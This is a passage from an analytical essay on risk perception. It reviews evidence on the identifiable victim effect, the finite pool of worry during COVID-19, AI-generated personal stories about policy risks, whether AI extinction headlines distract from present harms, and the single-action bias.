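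| Experiment | Before the letter | Average gift for Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (121 people) | No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First | Lesson about the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third (159 people) | Nothing added | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Fourth (165 people) | Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth | Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson and the arithmetic each roughly halved gifts to Rokia but did not increase gifts from people shown the statistics. In the third experiment, another group saw Rokia's story together with the figures and gave $1.43, much less than people who saw only her story. Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating sympathy for large numbers of people. If that is right, adding figures to a moving story about a hazard could make people care less.

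These experiments provide weaker evidence about feelings than about donations. In the first, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (r = 0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

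The letters also differed in how useful they made a gift seem. Readers of Rokia's story learned that their money would go to her and change her life for the better. Readers of the figures got no such assurance and could reasonably have wondered what a dollar would do for 11 million people. Small and colleagues accepted that this might have contributed to the difference in gifts. They designed the arithmetic experiment to avoid this problem, because doing arithmetic should not change how useful a gift seems.

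### How much of the effect remains

Later studies found a much smaller effect. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons of identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the difference between $2.83 and $1.17 in the first experiment is more than eight-tenths. The average correlation was 0.10 when researchers identified a single victim, but −0.09 when they identified a group.

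Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) then tested the finding again in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, a conceptual replication, meaning that it tested the same idea without copying every detail. They found no effect. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in the outcome, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%.

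Maier and his colleagues also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data. Lee and Feeley had seen little sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. Maier's team found moderate evidence of it and, after correcting for it, estimated the average correlation at 0.002. Effects were close to zero in the three largest studies in the collection, one of which had 12,802 participants.

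Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises their statistical method because it can pull an estimate towards zero twice, first through its assumptions about how large a real effect is likely to be, and again by averaging in a model with no effect. This is a reason not to rely on the figure of 0.002, but it does not affect the new experiment or the large studies, which support the same conclusion without the correction.

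Kogut and Ritov's findings have not replicated well either. When other researchers repeated one of their studies with 1,835 Americans, people were no more willing to donate to one child than to eight, whether or not they saw the children's names and pictures. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

The identifiable victim effect may still occur in particular circumstances. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) reports two studies in which people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, but people in a positive mood did not. On average, though, the effect now looks either very small or absent, and the dollar amounts from the Rokia experiments are a poor guide to how much a photograph can increase donations.

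Stronger emotion may not lead to larger donations. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which identifying a child increased emotion but did not make people more willing to donate. In one, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer aroused more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but people who read the letter were less willing to donate.

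These failures count against the collapse of compassion more than against the flattening curve. If people offer the same amount for one child as for eight, their compassion has not collapsed, but it has not grown with the number of children either. Equal gifts do not prove that people feel the same about both cases, because a $5 gift buys about the same amount of help whether one child needs it or a million do. A donor who values every life equally therefore has no obvious reason to give more to the larger group.

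A further difficulty for Elke Weber's argument is that donors feel sympathy for strangers, whereas people facing a hazard may fear for themselves. A larger number can also increase perceived risk, as it did in Yamagishi's study of causes of death. The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that people often respond weakly to differences between large numbers, particularly when they have nothing to compare them with. It does not establish that people are moved by a single identifiable person but not by statistics.

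### Writing oneself into a policy risk

Slovic thought that images and stories might supply the missing feeling. He cited a rally where campaigners piled 38,000 pairs of shoes in front of the US Capitol, one for each person killed by a handgun in a year. He also cited *The Diary of Anne Frank*, which conveys a feeling that the figure of six million dead does not. The lake graph that made warming look larger was a modest attempt to do the same, but it showed a fictional or distant town. A story about the reader's own life might have more effect.

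Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AI to produce such stories in *The As-If Machine*. The participant fills in a form about their circumstances. A language model, a program that generates text, uses the answers to write an opening in which a policy risk begins to affect that person. It then predicts the consequences and turns them into a plot. The participant continues the story, and the model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

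Early testers disliked being told how they felt, so the researchers instructed the program to suggest only events and physical details. The participants supplied most of the emotion, using words such as "feel", "worried" and "panic" more often than the program did. They accepted 4,068 of its 23,496 suggestions.

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. In the story, the participant needed a specialist but could not get an appointment for 14 months, because the government had cut grants that train specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day.

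Each experiment had two comparison groups. One group read an expert-written story on the same topic, either about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy or about a satellite attack, a scenario taken from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same program to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

Participants then answered questions about their views on policy and about psychological closeness, meaning how relevant the risk felt to their own lives and how easily they could imagine its effects. The table shows how many standard deviations higher the As-If Machine group scored.

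| Outcome and comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness increased by almost the same amount for both topics, and it also increased among people who disliked AI. The increases seem to have come mainly from people who would otherwise have felt the issue had very little to do with them. Many participants in the satellite experiment realised for the first time how much they depended on satellites, for example when paying by card.

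Closeness was also the easiest thing for the method to change. One question in the science experiment was whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and the As-If Machine group had just spent six minutes imagining that. The expert-written story was about a cure, so its readers had not had similar practice. The second experiment is a fairer test in this respect because both groups encountered a satellite attack scenario.

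### From feeling close to wanting action

Policy attitudes changed much less consistently. Participants who felt closer to a risk tended to support action against it. In the science experiment, the researchers estimated that increased closeness shifted attitudes by 0.33 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. But the total change in attitudes was only 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.24.

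Something else about the exercise may have reduced support by about 0.23 and cancelled most of the benefit. Alternatively, closeness may affect attitudes less than the correlation between them suggests, because people who already favour science funding may find it relevant to their lives for that reason. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledged that they had not assigned closeness at random and so could not show that it caused the change.

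Some participants' comments suggest why a vivid story might not increase support. For some, the 14-month wait made the risk easy to picture, but others did not believe it or did not accept that funding cuts would cause it. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about science funding as a policy, so they could become very worried about seeing a doctor without forming a view on training grants.

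Ashkinaze and colleagues think the main difference between the topics is that people already had firmer opinions on science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted attitudes to it more strongly. Among people who knew little about science funding, the As-If Machine did increase support, by 0.32 compared with the expert-written story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, but the effect was close to zero among people who knew more.

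The two experiments also measured attitudes differently, which makes it harder to compare the topics. The first used only two questions, one of them about how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about waiting 14 months for a doctor gives little reason to raise that rating. The second used seven questions, which dealt more directly with importance, spending and voting.

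In the satellite experiment, people also became more willing to vote against politicians who cut cybersecurity funding, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story. They stated this intention minutes after the writing, and neither experiment tested whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it. Neither measured worry directly, and someone can find a risk relevant and easy to imagine without being afraid of it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a personal story makes a distant risk feel closer, but mixed evidence that it makes people want something done. A risk that feels close is not necessarily real, and the researchers warned that someone could use the same method to make an invented danger feel personal.

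The two topics were a satellite attack and cuts to training grants, and neither is a slow AI harm. A satellite attack is sudden, and its effects fit easily into a story about one bad day. Cuts to training grants are closer to a gradual hazard, because the shortage of specialists develops over years. Attitudes changed less on that topic, but the two topics differed in too many other ways for slowness to be the obvious reason. People may have fewer fixed opinions about an unfamiliar AI harm, which would make their attitudes easier to change. But a story about a slow loss of trust in photographs would still have to begin with a particular event, and the reader might remember the event and miss the trend.

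## Whether worry about one danger crowds out worry about another

Campaigners who make a slow danger feel close still have to reach people who already worry about their health, their job or a war. The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people have only so much capacity for worry. Weber warned in 2006 that, if this is true, alarming people about the climate could leave them less concerned about something else. She therefore advised scientists and policy makers to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind. The hypothesis also implies that a new and pressing danger will reduce worry about a gradual one.

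### From coping with losses to competing worries

Weber credited the idea to a 1991 paper by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, although they had studied a slightly different question. They asked people whether they would prefer emotional events, such as two losses, to happen together or at different times, and people generally preferred to spread them out. Linville and Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping, which recover with time. Someone whose car has just been stolen would therefore rather wait a month to learn that the roof needs replacing.

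A limit on coping suggests that two troubles at once should feel worse than the same troubles a month apart, whereas a finite pool of worry implies that the second trouble makes the first feel smaller. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) trace the idea of a finite pool to a chapter Weber wrote in 1997 to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls.

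### Fourteen farmers

*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) reported the first direct test, run in 2002 with 14 farmers from the Argentine Pampas. Each farmer received maps and descriptions of two pieces of land, with six lots in each, and decided what to plant in the coming season using only historical climate information. The farmers then received a forecast of La Niña conditions, which meant a very dry spring, and made the same decisions again. For both rounds, they rated their worry about four things on a scale from 0 to 10.

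| Source of worry | Without forecast | With forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and its effect on taxes | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

Political worry fell even though the political situation was the same in both rounds, which looks like crowding out. But the four ratings together rose by 2.4 points, which should not happen if total worry is fixed. Worry about input prices changed most, rising twice as much as worry about the climate. The evidence for the fall in political worry (p < 0.10) was also weaker than the evidence for those two rises (p < 0.05).

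Later accounts have made the result look more consistent than it was. Weber's 2006 paper reported the fall in political worry but left out the rise in worry about input prices. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, wrote that farmers who saw the forecast were less concerned about other risks, although only one of the three other worries had fallen.

Hansen and his colleagues compared each farmer's two sets of answers, which removed the influence of lasting differences in temperament, wealth and land. However, no group of farmers repeated the exercise without the forecast, so some of the changes could have come from answering the same questions twice. Political worry also started near the top of the scale, so it could fall further than it could rise. With 14 farmers, the average would fall by half a point if only seven of them lowered their rating by one point and the rest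 kept theirs the same.

The study is better known for two correlations. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, both before the forecast (r = −0.50) and after it (r = −0.47). These correlations compare different farmers, so they do not show that one worry reduced the other in any farmer. Farmers whose land floods may worry mainly about the weather, while farmers with large tax bills worry mainly about the government, without either worry displacing the other. With 14 farmers, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is about −0.81 to 0.04. The second correlation comes from the same people, so it adds little independent support.

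### A fixed total or spreading worry

In its strict form, the hypothesis says that a person's worries about n dangers always add up to the same capacity K:

W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ = K.

If total worry is fixed at K and worry about one danger rises by 2 points, worry about the others must fall by a total of 2 points. In a looser form, total worry can be anything up to K, and crowding out starts only at that limit. A relaxed person could then take on a new worry and keep all the old ones. The looser form is more plausible but much harder to test, because a researcher who finds no crowding out can always suppose that people had not reached their limit.

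The rival hypothesis, affect generalization, is that worry about one danger raises worry about others. The classic example is Johnson and Tversky's experiment with sad and happy newspaper articles.

Worry may also fall for a less emotional reason. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes how people facing an acute threat may deliberately give a chronic hazard such as air pollution a lower priority for a while. They have judged which danger to deal with first, and may still have plenty of capacity to worry.

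Comparing different people is a poor way to choose between these accounts. Suppose an anxious person has 12 units of worry and a calm person has 6, all of it about the climate. When a pandemic arrives, each shifts half of their worry to the virus, so the anxious person has 6 units for each danger and the calm person has 3. Neither person's total has changed, but a survey during the pandemic would find that the person who worries more about the virus also worries more about the climate. Following the same people over time is more informative, because it can show whether those who became most worried about the new danger also lost the most worry about the old one.

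### What surveys found during the pandemic

Before 2020, supporters of the hypothesis relied mostly on coincidences of timing. Weber observed that as Americans became more concerned about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, they seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties. Ekinci and Van Lange cite Pew polls in which the share of Americans who considered climate change very serious fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, a period that included the financial crisis. They add that Americans may have been responding to changes in what politicians said about the climate.

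COVID-19 offered a better test. It arrived suddenly, frightened people in many countries, and had no direct bearing on how dangerous climate change was.

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. Three of the four measures of climate change's perceived seriousness did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the future of the UK, they were almost evenly divided.

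These results are good evidence that the pandemic did not change people's beliefs about the climate. They are weaker evidence about worry, and the researchers recommended that future studies include more emotional measures. Other events between the surveys, including mass climate protests and the Australian wildfires, could also have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. But people who had heard about these events did not change their views of how severe climate change is any more than people who had not.

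Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, asked about worry directly, using a Norwegian panel in which 7,998 people answered "How worried are you about climate change?" in January 2020 and January 2021. Average worry fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, among everyone who answered in either year, including people who took part only once.

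Worry about the climate fell, as a finite pool of worry predicts, but it did not fall more among people who worried more about catching the virus. In January 2021, 2,065 of the panel members also rated how much they worried that they or a family member would catch it. The correlation between worry about a family member catching it and the change in climate worry was only 0.03. The decline was also concentrated among people born before 1980. Younger people stayed about as worried about the climate as before, although they were no less worried about the virus than most older people.

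The Norwegian study has some limits as a test. A pandemic creates worries besides infection, and a person who had lost a job might have been preoccupied with money. Norway also had relatively few cases and deaths, and most people were not very worried about catching the virus. Under the looser form of the hypothesis, they may still have had capacity to worry about other dangers. Gregersen and colleagues also suggest that after ten months of infections and news about them, people may have become numb to the virus and reported less worry than they would have in the spring.

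In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) analysed nationally representative surveys from 28 European countries. Concern about climate change rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, including a slight increase between 2020 and 2021, and it rose most in countries where it had been low. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more worried about the climate, and the researchers concluded that fear of the virus had reinforced climate worry. The increase over time counts against crowding out. The link between the two fears is less informative, since an anxious person may report more of both.

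The study by Sisco and colleagues is more useful here because it followed individuals through the early months of the pandemic. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, a summary of the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, lists about 20,000 survey responses. About 15,000 came from repeated surveys between December 2019 and August 2020, and 5,000 from a representative American sample in April 2020. The researchers also collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities in the United States, Italy and China.

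When a person's worry about COVID-19 increased, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people had a fixed amount of worry, and lasting differences between anxious and calm people cannot explain it. Worry about terrorism was also higher when COVID-19 cases were higher, even though terrorism is unrelated to the virus. Some people saw a connection between COVID-19 and climate change, but this explained only part of the relationship between the two worries. A bad month at work or at home could still have raised both, so the results do not prove that one worry caused the other. The version published in 2023 more cautiously reports "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry.

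These studies all observed people in a real crisis, whereas Ekinci and Van Lange tried to produce crowding out by experiment. In May 2021, they randomly assigned 402 people in the UK to read a short text about either the threats of COVID-19 or the history of doors. Those who read about COVID-19 became more anxious, but no more or less willing to act in environmentally friendly ways. A second experiment, on helping refugees, also found no effect. Neither experiment supports the idea that fear of the virus used up people's motivation to deal with other problems. However, the researchers had planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so they could have missed a very small one. After more than a year of the pandemic, one more text about it may also have added little to what participants already felt.

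### The evidence from Twitter

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021, analysed by Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), people tweeted less about climate change as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Their tweets about it also contained less fear, anger and negative feeling.

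A larger study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covered nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. It scored emotion with three programs that look for particular words, and it controlled for media coverage of the climate, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. Expressions of fear and anxiety again declined when COVID-19 surged. The relationship was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

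These studies have an advantage over surveys because nobody prompted the writers to think about the climate. But the average emotion in a set of tweets depends on who is writing as well as how they feel. Suppose private individuals as a group post 100 tweets about the climate, 60 of them fearful, and organisations post another 100, 20 of them fearful, so that 40% of all the tweets express fear. If the individuals then post half as often because they are busy discussing the virus, the share falls to 33% (50 of 150 tweets), even though nobody has become less afraid.

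People may also tweet more calmly because they spend less time on the most alarming climate news. The 2025 study acknowledges that surveys seem to support the idea that worry holds steady while attention falls more strongly than they support a finite pool of worry. The Twitter evidence is therefore convincing about how much people talked about the climate, but much less so about how worried they were.

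Evensen and colleagues found a similar decline in nearly 124 million tweets from the UK. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 0.145% of tweets contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064% did, a fall of 56%. The people in their survey hardly changed their opinion of climate change over roughly the same period.

Extra tweets about the virus make every other topic a smaller share of the total, but this dilution must account for only a small part of the fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.5% of the total, which by itself would have lowered the share for "climate" only to 0.143%. Dilution could explain the whole decline only if more than half of all tweets had been about the pandemic. Most of the fall must therefore reflect a real loss of interest in posting about the climate. The pandemic had also ended large street protests, which had given people something to post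 about in 2019.

### Why attention runs short first

Attention is limited in a way that worry is not. A person can answer "extremely worried" to every question in a survey, but an extra hour a day spent reading about a virus has to come from something else, and an editor who puts the virus at the top of a page has to move another story down. Ekinci and Van Lange cite a count in which at least a quarter of front-page online news articles in 11 countries were about COVID-19 between January and October 2020.

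Survey questions also bring the danger to mind. Someone who has not thought about the climate for a month will think about it when a researcher asks, and will report the feeling the question evokes. The answer indicates how strong the worry is when something prompts it, but not how often the person worries.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Let t be the number of minutes a day that someone spends thinking about a danger, and s the strength of their worry during those minutes. The worry they feel over the whole day is then roughly

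t × s.

If s is 7 and t is 10, the total is 70. If a crisis reduces t to 4, the total falls to 28, but the person will still report a worry of 7 out of 10 in a survey. The studies did not measure worry in this way, so this is only one interpretation of their results. It would explain why people in surveys stayed worried about the climate while writing about it much less. On this interpretation, Weber's hypothesis could still be partly right, because a competing danger can reduce how much worry people feel in a day even if each worry is as strong as ever when it comes.

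This matters for how urgent a hazard feels, because a poll could show steady worry about a gradual hazard even as people stop discussing it, reading about it or asking politicians about it. Sudden dangers regain attention when they strike again. With a gradual hazard, no particular day prompts people to think about it again, so they may repeatedly set it aside for whatever is most pressing that week.

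Sisco's group found that when attention to COVID-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose. People were evidently discussing the pandemic's effects as well as the pandemic itself. A danger may therefore gain or lose attention depending on whether people see it as part of the crisis.

Attention can also affect which policies people want. *Credible Threat* studied how people in the United States perceived the coronavirus and climate change. According to Gregersen and colleagues, participants in its experiment tended to support policies against whichever threat they were focusing on. The researchers saw this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, but a limit on attention would explain it equally well.

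### Headlines about AI and extinction

A similar argument about crowding out has divided people who worry about AI. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that the distraction suits technology companies. Several of these harms are the kind that could accumulate in the way Kasirzadeh describes. If the critics are right, warnings about extinction could make it harder for people to notice a danger that builds up gradually.

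Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, but all the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

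The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms, and the third's about benefits of AI. The fourth group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

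Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures: how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome (capability), how likely the outcome was within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it happened (impact). The first experiment measured only capability. The researchers then realised that this question could mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

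The table shows how the existential headlines changed participants' ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if none were true, about three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the last column gives p-values that the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

| Judgment | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
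|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
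| Capability, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but not less capable of causing immediate harm. In the first experiment, they made people think it more capable of immediate harm too. That looks like worry spreading from one danger to another, but the evidence for this was weaker in the third experiment.

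Participants also took the immediate harms more seriously to begin with. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. Human extinction would be worse than biased hiring software, so the similar ratings suggest that people were not using the impact scale to compare the two directly.

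One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. Job losses may have seemed less important to people who had just read about the end of humanity. The headlines also seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, although that result was much less certain.

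The fall in perceived impact did not recur in the third experiment, where the rating rose by 0.11. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40 for that change, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely in a sample like that one. However, participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Even the people in the third experiment who saw no headlines had therefore read several statements about catastrophe by the time they finished, which may have made the groups more alike. The third experiment makes a substantial distraction effect on perceived impact doubtful, but it does not explain why one appeared in the second.

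### What the headline experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the idea that people who start taking extinction more seriously will automatically take present harms less seriously. But the main outcomes were judgments about what AI might do, and ratings of perceived risk are a poor guide to how much people worry.

The experiments also measured only the effect of reading five headlines a few minutes earlier, whereas critics of extinction stories are concerned about months or years of coverage. Repetition might gradually change which harms people think of first when they hear about AI, or people might become bored and ignore the stories. Testing a single exposure cannot show which is more likely. The experiments date from the first half of 2024, and people's reactions to such headlines may have changed as they learned more about AI.

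If the evidence from the pandemic is a guide, distraction is more likely to reduce people's attention to a danger than their worry about it, and the experiments were not designed to detect a loss of attention. Every participant answered questions that named the immediate harms. No one had to choose which article to read, which problem to discuss with a friend or which cause to give money to. In a better test, people would choose between articles about present and existential risks over several weeks, and then say what worried them about AI without being shown a list of harms.

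Much of the criticism concerns institutions. Newspapers have a limited number of reporters, parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings, and research funders have fixed budgets. Extinction warnings could take up time and money that would otherwise have gone to present harms, even if every reader and voter remained as worried about those harms as before. Politicians might also respond to the subject that gets the most coverage, whatever the public thinks of it. Experiments on individuals cannot show whether this has happened, so researchers would have to count articles, hearings and grants before and after the warnings became prominent.

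Such a count might not favour the critics. An editor with space for one story about AI has to choose between extinction and biased software, but may make room for both if readers become interested in AI. Coverage of unemployment rose with coverage of the virus because people saw the two as connected, and warnings about extinction could draw attention to AI's other harms in the same way.

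## Whether one protective step stops people taking more

Weber's last argument is that people who do worry about a danger often take one protective step and then neglect further worthwhile ones. She called this the single-action bias.

Weber describes fear as raising a "flag" to signal that something must be done. The flag comes down once the person acts and feels better. Because the relief comes from having acted, it can be complete even if most of the danger remains. People also differ in which step they take first, and it may not be the most effective one. Weber thought this pattern served early humans well because a single action was usually enough to deal with the dangers they faced.

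She was tentative about the cause, writing that the first step "presumably" reduces the feeling of worry. People can stop after one step for many other reasons, and the evidence she cited covers what they did, not how worried they were before and after.

### Midwestern farmers and radiologists

The idea came partly from Weber's research on American farmers. *Perception and expectation of climate change* (Weber, 1998) argued that the effects of climate change on agriculture would depend heavily on how farmers perceived it and responded. In the early 1990s, Midwestern farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to respond in one of three ways. Some changed how they farmed, for example by irrigating. Some protected themselves against price changes through the futures market, where they could fix a price before the harvest. Others lobbied for government measures such as ethanol taxes.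 According to Weber, farmers "hardly ever" did more than one of these, although a combination might have been advisable.

Whether this is surprising depends on how many farmers responded at all. If 20% of farmers make each of three possible responses, and making one has no effect on making another, then 38.4% will make exactly one (3 × 0.2 × 0.8²) and only 10.4% will make two or more. Nearly four in five of those who respond will make only one response, even though nothing has discouraged them from making another.

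If 90% of farmers had responded, about 55% would have made two or more responses under the same assumptions. Finding almost none who did would then be strong evidence that one response discourages others. Weber's 2006 paper describes concerned farmers as likely to make one of the changes but gives no percentages. Farmers may also have had lasting preferences about how to respond. A farmer who dislikes government intervention is unlikely to lobby for it, however worried he is.

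Weber's medical example is a 1991 study by Berbaum and colleagues. They found that radiologists often stop searching an X-ray after finding one lesion, and so miss others. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search.

A radiologist who stops searching after finding one lesion behaves like the farmers, but relief from worry explains this poorly. A lesion is bad news about the patient, so finding one should increase worry. The radiologist may feel satisfied at having found something to report, or may think that one lesion explains all the symptoms. A missed lesion does not prove that the search ended early, since a radiologist can look straight at an abnormality without recognising it.

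### Grain stores in the Pampas

More detailed evidence comes from the Argentine farmers whose worry ratings Weber used to support the finite pool of worry. Hansen and colleagues also asked these farmers about their usual practices. Those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (r = −0.52) and less likely to have ever signed up for crop insurance (r = −0.47). The researchers treated all three practices as protection against climate change and took the negative correlations as evidence of the single-action bias.

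However, most of these farmers had clearly taken more than one step.

| Practice | Share of farmers |
|---|---|
| Used futures contracts to price crops in 2001/02 | 100% |
| Used crop insurance | 83% |
| Had grain storage | 74% |
| Used irrigation | 8% |

If the same people answered all four questions, the average farmer used 2.65 of the four practices, and at least 57% of farmers used all three of futures contracts, insurance and storage.

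The correlation with irrigation also seems to depend on two people. Between 15 and 27 people answered each questionnaire, so the 8% who irrigated were probably two farmers. If 17 of 23 farmers had storage and neither of the two irrigators did, the correlation would be −0.52, the figure Hansen and colleagues reported. Two farmers picked at random from 23 would both be among the six without storage about 6% of the time. These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, but they show that the correlation may rest on very little evidence.

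The reported correlation of −0.47 with insurance is hard to reconcile with the table. If 17% of farmers had no insurance and 26% had no storage, at least 57% must have had both. If the two practices were unrelated, about 61% would have both. The true share can therefore be only slightly below 61%, and the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers cannot be lower than about −0.27. The reported figure may come from a different question or different respondents, or it may be a mistake.

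Even an accurate correlation would not show that farmers built storage first, or that building it relieved their worry. Grain storage mainly lets a farmer wait for a better price and does little to protect a crop from drought. Income and experience could also have affected who bought insurance, since farmers with higher incomes were more likely to insure (r = 0.43) and those who had farmed longer were less likely to (r = −0.41).

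Hansen and colleagues also looked for the bias in their planting exercise and did not find it. The farmers rated from 0 to 10 how much attention they expected to give four kinds of decision during the season. After the forecast of a dry spring, expected attention to crop pricing rose from 7.8 to 8.4, while expected attention to land allocation, the details of maize planting and other management decisions barely changed. Farmers who expected to give more attention to one kind of decision did not expect to give significantly less to the others. On average, they also planned maize on fewer plots at one of the two locations (1.5 instead of 1.9) and changed its planting date.

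The researchers pointed out that the farmers had considered all these decisions together and carried none of them out, so no completed step could have relieved their worry. This is a reasonable defence of the hypothesis, but it also makes the exercise a poor test of it. Weber's 2006 paper reported the two correlations and left out the negative result.

### When one step is enough

Stopping after one step is a mistake only if another step is worth its cost. Take a household with a 20% chance each year of a flood that costs it 100, so that its expected loss is 20. Each protective step halves whatever expected loss remains. The first step saves 10 a year, the second 5 and the third 2.5. If L is the original expected loss and c is the yearly cost of a step, step number n is worth taking when

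L / 2ⁿ > c.

The table adds the remaining expected loss to the cost of the steps.

| Steps taken | Expected loss remaining | Total if each step costs 4 | Total if each step costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The household should take two steps at a cost of 4 but only one at a cost of 6, so stopping at one is an error only in the first case. An observer who saw only that the household had raised its electricity meter and done nothing else could not tell which case applied. A household that strongly dislikes risk might reasonably pay for an extra step in either case, while one that has run out of money might be unable to afford even a worthwhile step.

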